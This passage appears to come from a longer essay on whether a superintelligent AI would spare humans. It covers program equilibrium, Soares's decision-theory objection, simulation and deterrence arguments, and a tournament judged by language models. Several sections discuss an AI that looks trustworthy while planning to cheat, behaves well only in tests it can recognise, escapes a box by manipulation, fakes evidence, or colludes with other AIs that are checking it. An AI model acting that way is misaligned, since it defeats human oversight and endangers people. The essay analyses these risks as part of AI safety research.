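The exception is a domain so simple and closed that everyone knows the best play. No player, however intelligent, can beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe. The weaker side therefore has reason to prefer deals that leave few possible moves. One example is an exchange through a locked box that opens only when both sides have handed over their part, which works as long as the stronger side cannot pick the lock.

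### Programs that read each other

Promises would be easier to trust if each side could read the other's mind. Programs can do something similar, because one program can take another's code as input. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf and neither would gain by submitting a different one.

Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma pays each player 3 dollars for mutual cooperation and 1 dollar for mutual defection, and pays a lone defector 5 dollars. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both get 3 dollars. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1 dollar, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played once. Tennenholtz extended this to other games. *Characterising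 Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes the result that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

Comparing two texts takes almost no intelligence, so a human and an ASI could both submit this program, provided the program controlled what each of them did. But the method is fragile, because the two programs defect against each other if one player adds a comment to the code or writes it in another programming language.

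*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that look for proofs instead. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove, in a standard system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, this rule seems circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They still cooperate because of Löb's theorem, the same result that limits what an AI can prove about its successor. According to the theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

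1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. The system of arithmetic can prove step 3 itself, because it follows from the two programs' code.
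5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

The two programs can differ in language, style and even the system of logic they use. If a FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit it, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

A FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get 5 dollars by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and describe another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with FairBots and with itself but defects against unconditional cooperators. To defend this, they compare an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus, which could mutate and make its host much sicker but doesn't. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. Barasz and colleagues add that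 if a virus could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly, people might well negotiate with it. A weak agent can therefore get a PrudentBot to cooperate by making its own behavior depend on what the PrudentBot will do.

### What the theorems require of unequal programs

A FairBot may have to search forever, because proofs can be of any length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limits each program to proofs of a certain length. A bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that two such programs cooperate once the limit is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do if the limit were very large, and all of them gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. The usual mistake was to expect both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof.

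Two programs can cooperate with unequal limits, as long as each has enough reasoning power. Critch proved that for any two programs of a suitable kind, there is a threshold r such that they cooperate whenever both limits are above r. If r were a million characters, a program with a limit of two million would cooperate with one whose limit was a trillion.

The weaker program can do this because it only has to use the stronger program's rule, which is to cooperate if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. It does not have to retrace the stronger program's search. Raising the search limit barely complicates the rule, since writing a number a million times as large takes only about 20 more binary digits.

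The length of proof a program must consider depends on the other program, though. In Critch's theorem, it must grow with the length of the other program's code, and the threshold can differ from pair to pair. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length, so trying them all would take impossibly long. A much weaker agent might therefore be able to prove that an ASI will cooperate if the ASI's rule for cooperating is short and clear. If that rule were spread across trillions of learned parameters, the weaker agent might never find a proof, even if the ASI meant to cooperate.

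A wide enough gap can prevent cooperation between programs. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs whose cooperation depends on increasingly strong logical assumptions. Any program of the type they study that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to cooperate with programs far enough along the series.

Equal limits may not be enough either. Suppose a FairBot meets a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular program and defects only if it finds one. Its search fails against the FairBot, so it cooperates. To learn this, the FairBot must prove that the search will fail, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a proof can be longer than any the search considers. The paper's example is a program that looks for a proof that it will defect against itself,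 cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. Finding a proof would make the proof false, so the program finds none and defects. If there were always a proof, within the same limit, that a failed search had failed, the program would have found a proof of its own defection, which is a contradiction.

No one has determined whether the FairBot's proof fits within its limit. With a sufficiently larger limit, it would find the proof and cooperate. In this case, a wider gap helps only when the FairBot is the stronger program.

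### Simulation in one direction

A program can also find out what another program will do by running it. Two programs that did this to each other would never finish, because each would simulate the other simulating it. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld avoided this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. If ε is 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, when one program cooperates outright and all the others copy it. Against this program, an unconditional defector gets an average of 1.20 dollars instead of the 3 dollars it could get by cooperating. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld's program also cooperates with FairBots. But it cannot sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem,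 and with three or more players the number of simulations can grow very quickly.

Simulation is much harder than proof for the weaker side, because the weaker side has to run the stronger agent. Humans could not run a copy of an ASI that used most of the world's chips, although the ASI might be able to simulate them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) models one-way simulation, in which one player can give up some utility to learn the other's action and then plays its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, this does not help the weaker side, because the best response is always to defect.

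In other games, being predictable can help the weaker side a great deal. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10. Each gets that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. One player can predict the other perfectly, and the other knows this. The weaker predictor can name 9, and the stronger one, foreseeing this, does best by naming 1. But this works only if the stronger player always takes the best response available. If it were known to have committed to refusing such demands, the weaker player would have no reason to make them.

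Language models offer a compromise between proof and simulation because they can read code much as a human programmer does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate readers of each other's policies. An approximate reader can make mistakes that others exploit. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

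### Soares's objection

These results have encouraged some people to hope that a superintelligent AI would leave humans a share of the universe because of its decision theory. Nate Soares argues against this in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He groups the relevant theories together as logical decision theory, under which an agent should take into account that others may have predicted its choice and acted on the prediction.

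Suppose a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. You should take only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. But if it fills the closed box whatever it expects you to do, you should take both. Agents that follow logical decision theory therefore cooperate only when the other side's action depends on theirs, and would defect against anything that cooperates regardless of what they do.

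Soares then imagines humans who have locked an AI that wants only paperclips in a box. They offer to release it if it will later give them half the universe. They study its code, do not fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50 percent chance that it will pay. An average return of a quarter of the universe sounds good to them, so they let it out. But like the rock, they would also have cooperated with an AI that meant to cheat them, as long as it looked the same, and cheating gets the AI twice as many paperclips.

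Suppose an AI promises humans a share s of the universe in exchange for its release. Let a be the chance that humans release an AI that would keep this promise, and b the chance that they release one that would break it. An honest AI can expect a(1 − s) of the universe, and a cheat can expect b. Honesty is the better strategy only if humans can tell the two apart well enough that b is less than a(1 − s). If s is one half, they must be less than half as likely to release a cheat as an honest AI.

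The AI has reason to make itself readable so that humans can tell whether it will cooperate, but Soares argues that it has even more reason to look readable while planning to cheat. It could hide a feature in a part of its mind that humans do not understand and cooperate only with agents able to find it, which would exclude humans but not another ASI. Soares's objection therefore concerns the gap in intelligence and not the level, since two ASIs that could read each other could still make a deal. Soares also doubts that events would get this far, because he expects the AI to manipulate its way out of the box.

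Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result that matches the objection. They assume that each program sees only partial information about the other, and that both players can always switch to a program that looks the same but behaves differently. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game without code-reading. In the prisoner's dilemma, only one side needs this ability for both to defect. That side will always switch to defecting because the other cannot see the change, and the other's best reply is then to defect too. Testing an AI's behavior does not solve the problem if the AI can tell tests from real situations, because it can behave well only in the tests.

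### Smaller shares, readable agents and intermediaries

A commenter on Soares's post accepts the argument for large shares but not for tiny ones. The commenter says an AI might still spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want, and a millionth of the universe would be enormous to them. The algebra supports this, because at a share of one millionth, honesty is the better strategy if a cheat's chance of release is only a millionth lower than an honest AI's.

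Soares replies that a superintelligence could examine records of what the humans looked at, or scan their brains, and become almost certain that they had not based their decision on the right evidence. To withhold a single star system, it would need about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, enough to reduce its doubt to about one part in 40 billion trillion. Soares offers this as a guess, which is plausible if the humans plainly looked in the wrong place, but less so if their judgment really did depend slightly on what the AI would do. Even if the commenter is right, the AI might kill a great many people in a conflict before it used any resources to help the survivors.

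A more ambitious reply is that the stronger side could take on most of the effort of making itself understood. Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it is extremely hard. An ASI could redesign itself around a simple rule, prove that it will follow that rule, and give humans the proof to check. Duclaux and colleagues used this approach in their own work. AI agents wrote most of its 159,000 lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and nobody had to trust the agents because a small program checked every step.

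Humans still had to choose the definitions and statements. A proof that an AI will give humans half the universe is useful only if it correctly defines what they will receive. Soares gives the example of a deal for diamonds, which the AI could satisfy with something worthless unless the humans had defined diamonds in terms the AI itself uses. The proof must also cover the code that ends up in control, including any successor the AI builds. Nobody yet knows how to prove such things about a large neural network.

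Soares adds that people who could verify a bargain like this would not need it. They could keep the AI switched off unless it designed a new AI that would verifiably serve human interests and leave a thousandth of the universe for paperclips. If it refused, they could try another AI. This is a good argument against planning to bargain with a misaligned AI, but it also implies that verification could make cooperation possible across a very wide gap.

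Humans might also rely on an intermediary, such as a small program that both sides could read. It might hold what the AI had promised until humans had done their part, provided that the AI could not take control of it. Or humans could check an AI slightly more capable than they are, which could check a more capable one, and so on up to the ASI. Suppose each check has a 5 percent chance of failing, one failure is enough to let a cheat through, and honest AIs always pass. A cheat then gets through ten checks about 40 percent of the time, so humans could ask for half the universe and honesty would still be the AI's better option. With fourteen checks, a cheat gets through 51 percent of the time, and cheating becomes the better option. If humans asked for only a tenth, the chain could have up to 44 checks.

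This calculation assumes that the AIs in the chain are on the humans' side. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AIs meant to check one another will collude instead. They simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation represents collusion, and the programs generally cooperated more as they learned more about each other. They suggest limiting what AIs can know about one another, but an intermediary has to know a great deal about the ASI to check it.

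## Whether restraint toward the weak survives the possibility of a strongest agent

The hope behind vertical reciprocity is that an ASI might spare humans for the sake of its own future, even if they can neither threaten nor check it. This can work in the chain of civilizations because any civilization may later meet a stronger one. In reality, there may be a strongest agent, and an ASI that took over the Earth might be that agent.

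### How likely a stronger judge has to be

Suppose an agent loses c by sparing a weaker one and would gain g if a stronger agent later spared it. Let r be the probability that the first agent is spared only because of its restraint. This requires a stronger agent that has power over it, knows how it treated the weaker one, and spares it for that reason. The expected gain from restraint is rg − c, so restraint is worthwhile when r is at least c/g. Stronger agents that would spare everyone or exploit everyone don't change r, and any that would punish restraint reduce it.

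In the chain of civilizations, the payoffs are 3, 2 and 0, so c is 1 and g is 2, which means r has to be at least 1/2.

A lower r is enough for an agent with diminishing returns. Suppose 60 units are at stake, and the stronger side either takes them all or splits them equally. If v units are worth ln(1 + v), a formula that Michael Glass uses in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), then 60 units are worth 4.11 and 30 units are worth 3.43. Sparing the weak loses the agent 0.68 (c) and being spared gains it 3.43 (g), so r has to be only about 0.20. For an agent that values every unit equally, c and g are both 30, so r has to be 1.

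| How the agent values resources | Units at stake | Share left to the weaker side | Required r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | 60 | Half | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic | 1,000,000 | Half | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic | 60 | 1 percent | 0.02 |
| Every unit equal | Any number | Any share | 1.00 |

The logarithmic agent loses about the same utility by giving up half of the resources at stake, however large the total, but keeping half instead of nothing is worth more to it when the total is larger. Restraint therefore becomes easier to justify as both sides grow richer, and easier still if the weak ask for only a small share. Neither greater wealth nor a smaller request makes restraint easier to justify for an insatiable agent.

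For r to be high, several conditions must all be likely. If an agent sees a 60 percent chance that a stronger one will arrive, an 80 percent chance that the newcomer will know its record, and a 50 percent chance that the newcomer follows the rule, r is 0.24. That is enough for the logarithmic agent with 60 units at stake, but less than half of what the chain of civilizations requires.

### Unraveling from the top

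Suppose the chain ends at civilization 100, and everyone knows it. Civilization 100 has nobody to fear, so it exploits 99 however well 99 has behaved. Civilization 99 foresees this and has nothing to gain by sparing 98, so it exploits 98. The same reasoning continues down to civilization 2, which exploits 1. The result would be the same in a chain of a million civilizations.

Restraint unravels this way only if every civilization knows its rank. Suppose instead that only the strongest knows its rank, while each of the others knows that a stronger one will come but not whether that one is the strongest. Let p be the probability that the stronger civilization is not the strongest. It then follows the rule with probability p and exploits regardless with probability 1 − p, so r equals p. If p is at least 1/2, restraint survives among all civilizations except the strongest.

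The strongest civilization may also show restraint if it does not know its rank. A civilization that knows it is one of the two strongest, and thinks it equally likely to be either, has an r of 1/2, which is just enough for restraint. If it knows only that it is one of the ten strongest, r is 0.9. An insatiable agent would still exploit the weak in both cases, because r is less than 1.

Whether restraint toward the weak protects humans depends on the rank of the agent that has them in its power. If that agent is an ASI that knows nothing stronger exists, restraint by other agents does not protect them.

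### Agents that reason alike

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gets similar results without any record of past conduct. In its "donation ladder", each person on a long list chooses between giving 5 dollars to the next person down and keeping 2 dollars. They all reason in similar ways, and none of them knows their place on the list. Anyone who gives can therefore expect that the person above is giving too, so people who give tend to get 5 dollars, while people who keep the money tend to get only 2. Recipients never have to repay the person who gave to them.

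If people know their places, the first person has nobody above them and keeps the money. The second expects nothing from the first, so they keep the money too, and so on down the list.

How alike the agents must be depends on c/g, the same ratio as before. If two agents make the same choice 80 percent of the time, giving raises the chance of receiving from 20 to 80 percent, an increase of 0.6. Giving is worthwhile when this increase is at least c/g. On the ladder c/g is 2/5, so agents who match 70 percent of the time are just similar enough.

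The first person might give anyway if they were updateless, meaning that they follow the plan they would have chosen before learning their place, which is for everyone on the list to give. But an updateless first person ends up 2 dollars poorer, and someone who is not updateless when they learn they are first has no reason to become updateless. An ASI that discovered it was the strongest agent would be in the same position, and its intelligence alone would not determine whether it was updateless.

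Greater intelligence could make things worse. The 42nd person keeps the money only because of what they expect the 41 people above them to do, and Oesterheld suggests that people that far down might do better by not thinking about it. More capable agents would probably follow the reasoning to its end. Hofstadter similarly guessed that faster thinkers would do worse in Wolf's button game.

Oesterheld applies the ladder to civilizations that conceal how strong they are. The leader of one discovers a primitive neighbor, and advisers recommend destroying it for its resources. If leaders elsewhere reason alike, sparing the neighbor is evidence that stronger civilizations will spare the leader's own. Concealment helps preserve this reason for restraint, because if every civilization displayed its power, the strongest would learn that it had nobody to fear.

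The benefit could also come from agents that the ASI will never meet. In a large enough universe, some distant civilizations probably reason about such choices much as it does. Suppose one wants only to prevent suffering and has little left to prevent, while another wants art and already has plenty, but also has a lot of suffering it could prevent. Each could do far more for the other's values than for its own, and if their choices correlate, each has a reason to help the other. An ASI could gain in this way only if it cares about places it will never see and if others can work out what it wants. A paperclip maximizer that values paperclips anywhere might gain, but an AI that only wants to run one factory would not.

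It is less clear that humans would benefit. Oesterheld argues that agents can safely exclude those who do not cooperate in this way at all, because no cooperator has to fear that exclusion. Excluding any cooperators would be risky, for the same reason that a cutoff based on power is. An ASI might conclude that most humans do not reason this way and can therefore safely be left out.

### A tournament of written strategies

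Glass's tournament shows which rules do well when agents can read one another's strategies. It uses the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The motivating example is first contact between two species, where the stronger species can study the weaker one's culture and norms before deciding whether to exploit it.

Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English. An AI model reads both documents and decides whether the dictator's strategy calls for sharing the 60 units equally or taking them all. This is a version of program equilibrium with prose in place of code. Each of the nine strategies played dictator once against every strategy, including a copy of itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

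| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Those who share only with cooperators | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional giver | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Those who share with reciprocators but not with takers | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
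| Anti-exploiter | Anyone whose strategy seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with one another | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Anyone whose choice depends on the other's strategy in a complex way | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

(The counts include each strategy's decision about its own copy.)

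Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same pairs. Sol agreed with Opus on 97.5 percent of them, Fable agreed with Opus on 96.3 percent, and Sol and Fable agreed with each other on 93.8 percent. The three models differed on only five pairs, which all raised borderline questions, such as whether a lenient strategy counted as helping takers.

Conditional strategies did best because receiving one share makes up for giving about five. Selfish took everything it could, but only Generous shared with it. Selfish never did better against any opponent than Cooperation coalition, which also takes from players that take. Glass acknowledges that a population of only Selfish players would still be an equilibrium, because no strategy earns more against them than Selfish.

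The judges' choices also increased cooperation. When Mirror meets its own copy, its rule is equally consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking. The judges chose sharing, which Glass thinks whoever wrote such a rule would intend. Two real civilizations following this rule would have no judge to choose between the two outcomes.

Glass then simulated populations in which higher-earning strategies spread. With strong selection and 2,000 random starting mixes, about 80 percent of runs ended with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each making up a third of the population. The rest ended with Mirror, Chivalry and the three most lenient strategies, including Generous.

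These outcomes reflect a conflict between two kinds of enforcer, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry. Both share with cooperators and punish takers, but they treat Generous differently. The coalition takes from Generous because unconditional giving rewards takers. Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous, including the coalition. When the two meet, each takes from the other, and together they lose about 40 percent of the value they would have had by sharing. Yet the populations they produce differ in total welfare by only 0.3 percent. Glass suggests that first contact might fail in this way, because two civilizations with nearly the same moral code could punish each other. Milder punishments would avoid most of the loss.

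A weak species that would share with anyone would be safe among followers of Chivalry, but the coalition would exploit it. Chivalry's population can sustain itself only if a follower gains more from receiving one share than it loses by giving four. Under Glass's formula, this requires more than about 26 units at stake. The population also disappears if about 11 percent of the strategies' authors care about everyone's total welfare instead of their own. Those authors do not favor the unconditional giver, because punishing those who help takers discourages taking.

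Cooperation collapses when sharing is worth too little. Suppose taking everything is worth 1 to the dictator and an equal split is worth σ to each player. The Selfish strategy makes up 91 percent of the population when σ is 0.05, ties with three conditional strategies at 0.5, and has almost vanished by 0.55. An agent that values every unit equally has a σ of 0.5, so only agents that prefer a gamble to its average result would fall below that.

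This threshold assumes that players take both roles equally often, so a player who shares as dictator is soon the recipient when the same opponent decides. Suppose an agent expects to be the recipient only r times for each time it is the dictator. With c equal to 1 − σ and g equal to σ, sharing pays when σ is at least 1/(1 + r). If r is 0.25, σ must be at least 0.8. If r is 0, as it is for an agent that knows it is the strongest, σ must be 1, which means that sharing must cost nothing.

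A permanently weaker agent never becomes the dictator. It can publish a generous strategy, and a player using Mirror would share with it, but it cannot reward the player for sharing. That reward has to come from a stronger agent that reads the player's strategy. Glass accepts that an agent needs some chance of becoming the dictator to have standing in the game. The tournament therefore supports conditional cooperation among agents that might each become the dictator, but it does not show that the strongest agent would spare one that never could.

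### Aliens an ASI might meet

An ASI that took over the Earth would not know at first whether anything stronger existed. Some writers argue that it should therefore keep its makers alive, or "preserve progenitors". Sparing humans would leave its options open, because killing them is irreversible. If the ASI later met aliens, or AIs that aliens had built, living humans would be evidence that it could be trusted around weaker agents.

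In Robin Hanson and colleagues' "grabby aliens" model, fast-expanding civilizations are so rare that humans might not meet one for hundreds of millions of years. An ASI that valued each year one part in a million less than the year before would give almost no weight to a meeting 100 million years away. If it discounted by one part in a billion instead, the r that a logarithmic agent needs would rise only from 0.20 to 0.22.

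*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes to make such a meeting matter more by broadcasting a rule into space now. Under this rule, aliens should treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well, and humans will do the same for any AI the aliens create. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so an AI that asked whether anyone there had heard the message would wait about five million years for a reply. Commenters doubt that current transmitters could reach that far, or that any listener would understand the message.

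*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an ASI probably wouldn't meet anything much stronger than itself. Technology probably has limits, and a superintelligence might reach them quickly compared with the time it takes to travel between galaxies. AIs that met in space would then be roughly equal, with no single strongest agent, but they could still do each other great harm. An ASI might therefore want a good reputation with its equals, though not because a stronger agent might judge it.

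Equals may have better ways to judge one another than asking how they treated their makers. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same collection, suggests that AIs could inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves to be easy to verify. If an alien AI could read an ASI's plans, the survival of humans would add little evidence. Defenders of preserving one's makers reply that it is dangerous to open one's mind to a stranger who may be stronger and may be hiding its own plans, and that living humans can serve as evidence without the ASI exposing anything else.

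However, an ASI could fake this evidence. It could force people to seem content, or kill them and fabricate records of happy lives. If aliens expected such fakes, they would ignore the evidence, and an ASI that foresaw this would have no reason to spare anyone. Distant telescopes might catch some lies, since light from Earth carries a record of its past, but they would reveal little about how people felt. Defenders admit they have no strong answer. Oesterheld's argument is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies on agents reasoning similarly, not on reputation. An ASI that only pretended to help would have to expect similar agents to do the same to it.

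Even genuine evidence might not distinguish a trustworthy ASI from a ruthless one. If leaving humans a planet means giving up almost nothing, a ruthless ASI could do it too. Giving up more would send a clearer signal, but it would also raise the r the ASI needs.

### Norms on a cosmic scale

An ASI might also worry about a whole community of stronger agents. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" for whichever agents have preferences that dominate on the largest scale. These could be advanced civilizations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite or one of many and our world may be simulated.

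Members of the host might share norms, much as countries do. They could develop these norms by meeting or, if they are too far apart to meet, by predicting one another's choices. They could also influence places they cannot reach, if agents there care about what happens elsewhere and expect the host to respond to what they do. Bostrom argues that humans and any ASI they build would then have both prudential and moral reasons to respect the norms.

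This raises r only if the norms protect weak agents. Bostrom does not assume what the norms require, and mentions that influence over them might depend on population, energy, age or power. Norms that mostly reflected the wishes of the powerful might let an ASI treat its makers as it liked.

They might also have a cut-off above human level. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* argues that advanced AIs would deal with one another for benefits they can verify, and that humans are not intelligent enough to join. Other AIs would then not see killing humans as a betrayal. Oesterheld's warning about narrow limits matters less here, because an ASI able to verify such deals would be above the cut-off.

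### Rewards from simulators

If the world might be a simulation, even an ASI that found no equal in it could not be sure that it was the strongest agent. Bostrom calls one way this could restrain an AI "anthropic capture". As Habdank (2026) describes it in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, an AI with modest goals that thinks it may well be in a simulation might behave in ways it expects the simulators to reward. Because its goals are modest, such an AI gives up little by complying, so c is small.

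But the AI would have to guess what the simulators want. Hanson argues that people who may be living in a simulation should, other things equal, live more for today, try to be entertaining and care less about others. Habdank therefore proposes training AIs on a worldview in which the simulation exists for humanity's sake and ends if humanity does. An AI that accepted this would have a strong reason to protect people, though Habdank acknowledges that the most misaligned systems may be the least likely to accept it.

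Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests giving AIs better evidence about who the simulators are. If humans align a superintelligence, they should later run many simulations of societies on the verge of building one. If a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world and commits to leaving the humans there free on Earth, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms those humans, it gets at most a computer to run on. A misaligned AI in the real world could not tell whether it was in a simulation, so it might spare humans to be safe.

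Let s be the chance that the AI is in such a simulation. Sparing humans gains it ten planets with probability s and loses it one planet with probability 1 − s, so sparing them is worthwhile when s is at least 1/11, or about 9 percent. This holds even for a paperclip maximizer that values every planet equally. An insatiable agent usually needs certainty because it can gain no more than it gives up, but here the simulators offer ten times as much. They are willing to do so because each extra planet matters less to them, and they would gladly trade a few for the lives of people in worlds where alignment failed.

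The AI may lose more than a planet if sparing humans delays its expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate that each year of delay loses the AI one five-billionth of the reachable universe, and allows that rival aliens could raise the loss to one part in a hundred million. The simulators could still cover that loss by offering one part in ten million.

In comments Matolcsi quotes, Soares objects that if humans were almost certain to fail, the worlds in which they succeed could be too rare to provide enough resources for all the others. Matolcsi replies that success need not be likely from our present position, because simulators could come from any similar civilization, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares also doubts that the simulators would want to use their resources this way. Matolcsi intends to do so, and hopes publishing the plan will give AIs evidence that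 others would too.

The larger problem is that other simulators might reward the opposite conduct, perhaps to test how ruthless an AI can be or to choose an opponent for a video game. Suppose an AI sees a 6 percent chance of simulators who would give it ten planets for sparing humans and a 4 percent chance of simulators who would give it ten for killing them. Sparing humans then gains it an average of 0.2 planets from the simulators but loses it an average of 0.9 because the world is probably real. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares see no particular reason why simulators would favor AIs that treat humans well. Matolcsi answers that descendants of humans have more reason than most to simulate this period. This seems plausible, but the argument then depends on a guess about who runs simulations.

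The supplement also points out that an AI could learn to recognize the real world, because the real world is far larger than any test environment and contains a full explanation of how the AI came to exist. This is a serious problem for companies that hope to fool an AI with their own simulations. Matolcsi's simulators would be much more advanced than the AI and would need to fool it only while it was young. The AI therefore has to bind itself before it becomes much more intelligent, and trying to test whether it is in a simulation counts as breaking the deal.

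When an AI commits to restraint also matters if it is trying to please aliens or a cosmic host. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons to follow cosmic norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilization would no longer have. An AI that put off committing until it knew its rank could discover that it was the strongest and drop its restraint. To prevent this, it would have to bind its later self and all its successors, which Matolcsi says would require it to solve most of the alignment problem first. Many people might also die before the AI made that commitment, because its safest way to take over might be quick and violent.

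## Whether the weaker side can still deter the stronger

An AI that knew that nothing stronger existed would not have to fear being judged by a stronger agent later, but the humans it faced might still be able to hurt it. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to harm the attacker. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt an enemy differs from the power to defeat it. For example, bees cannot defeat a bear, but they can deter it from raiding the hive if their stings hurt more than the honey is worth.

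### What a threat needs

Suppose the stronger side would gain G by attacking and would suffer harm H if the weaker side retaliated. The weaker side retaliates only if its weapons survive the attack, which happens with probability s, and if it then chooses to use them, which happens with probability w. The stronger side does better not to attack when swH is greater than G. If G is 10, H is 100, and s and w are both one half, the expected harm is 25, so the attack is not worthwhile.

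The weaker side therefore must be able to do enough harm, keep that ability through an attack, and convince the attacker that it would use it. It does not need to match the attacker's strength or have any chance of winning. If G and H both grow tenfold, the inequality still holds, so deterrence can work at every level of capability. A wider gap in capability can undermine deterrence, for instance when the same damage matters less to an AI that produces more.

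Small nuclear arsenals are the standard example of how a weaker side can deter a stronger one. A state with several thousand warheads might consider a surprise attack on a state with 100. Even if the attack had a 95 percent chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others, it would have only about a 0.6 percent chance of destroying all 100. On average five would survive, enough to destroy several cities.

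A larger arsenal might still help in disputes short of war. Matthew Kroenig found that in a crisis between two nuclear states, the one with more warheads tends to win. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, corrected errors in the data and a bias in the statistics, and concluded that this result was much less certain than it had seemed. The result also depended heavily on how researchers classified the crises. Even if Kroenig is right, being able to make a rival back down in a crisis does not mean a state could attack that rival safely.

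The weakest part of a threat is often the will to carry it out. Retaliation cannot undo an attack and may provoke another, so the threat can be empty, as in the zinc game. One remedy is a device that retaliates automatically. Schelling proposed another in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the "threat that leaves something to chance." Suppose a strong state would gain 10 by seizing an island that is worth 20 to a weak state, and each would lose 100 in a war. Nobody would believe a threat of certain war. But the weak state could send ships to take the island back, with a 15 percent risk that the clash would grow into a war. That is an average loss of 15 for each side, which the weak state would accept to recover the island but the strong state would not accept to keep it.

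This threat works only if neither side can fully control what happens once the ships arrive. An opponent that could manage the clash precisely could remove the risk of war that makes the threat effective.

### Ratios and differences

When deterrence fails, the two sides fight, and the question is whether their chances depend on relative or absolute strength. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two standard forms. If C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' efforts, side 1 wins with probability

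- C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ) in the ratio form
- 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))) in the difference form

The numbers m and k set how much an advantage in effort counts. The table gives the weaker side's chance of winning.

| Form | 1 against 2 | 10 against 20 | 11 against 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, m = 1 | 33% | 33% | 48% |
| Ratio, m = 3 | 11% | 11% | 44% |
| Difference, k = 0.1 | 48% | 27% | 48% |
| Difference, k = 1 | 27% | 0.005% | 27% |

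Multiplying both sides' efforts by ten leaves the weaker side's chance of winning unchanged in the ratio form, but in the difference form it can reduce a reasonable chance to almost none. Adding ten to both efforts doesn't affect the chances in the difference form, and brings them closer to even in the ratio form. So when the gap between the sides is a fixed ratio, only the ratio form gives the weaker side the same chance at every level. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both forms from axioms, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

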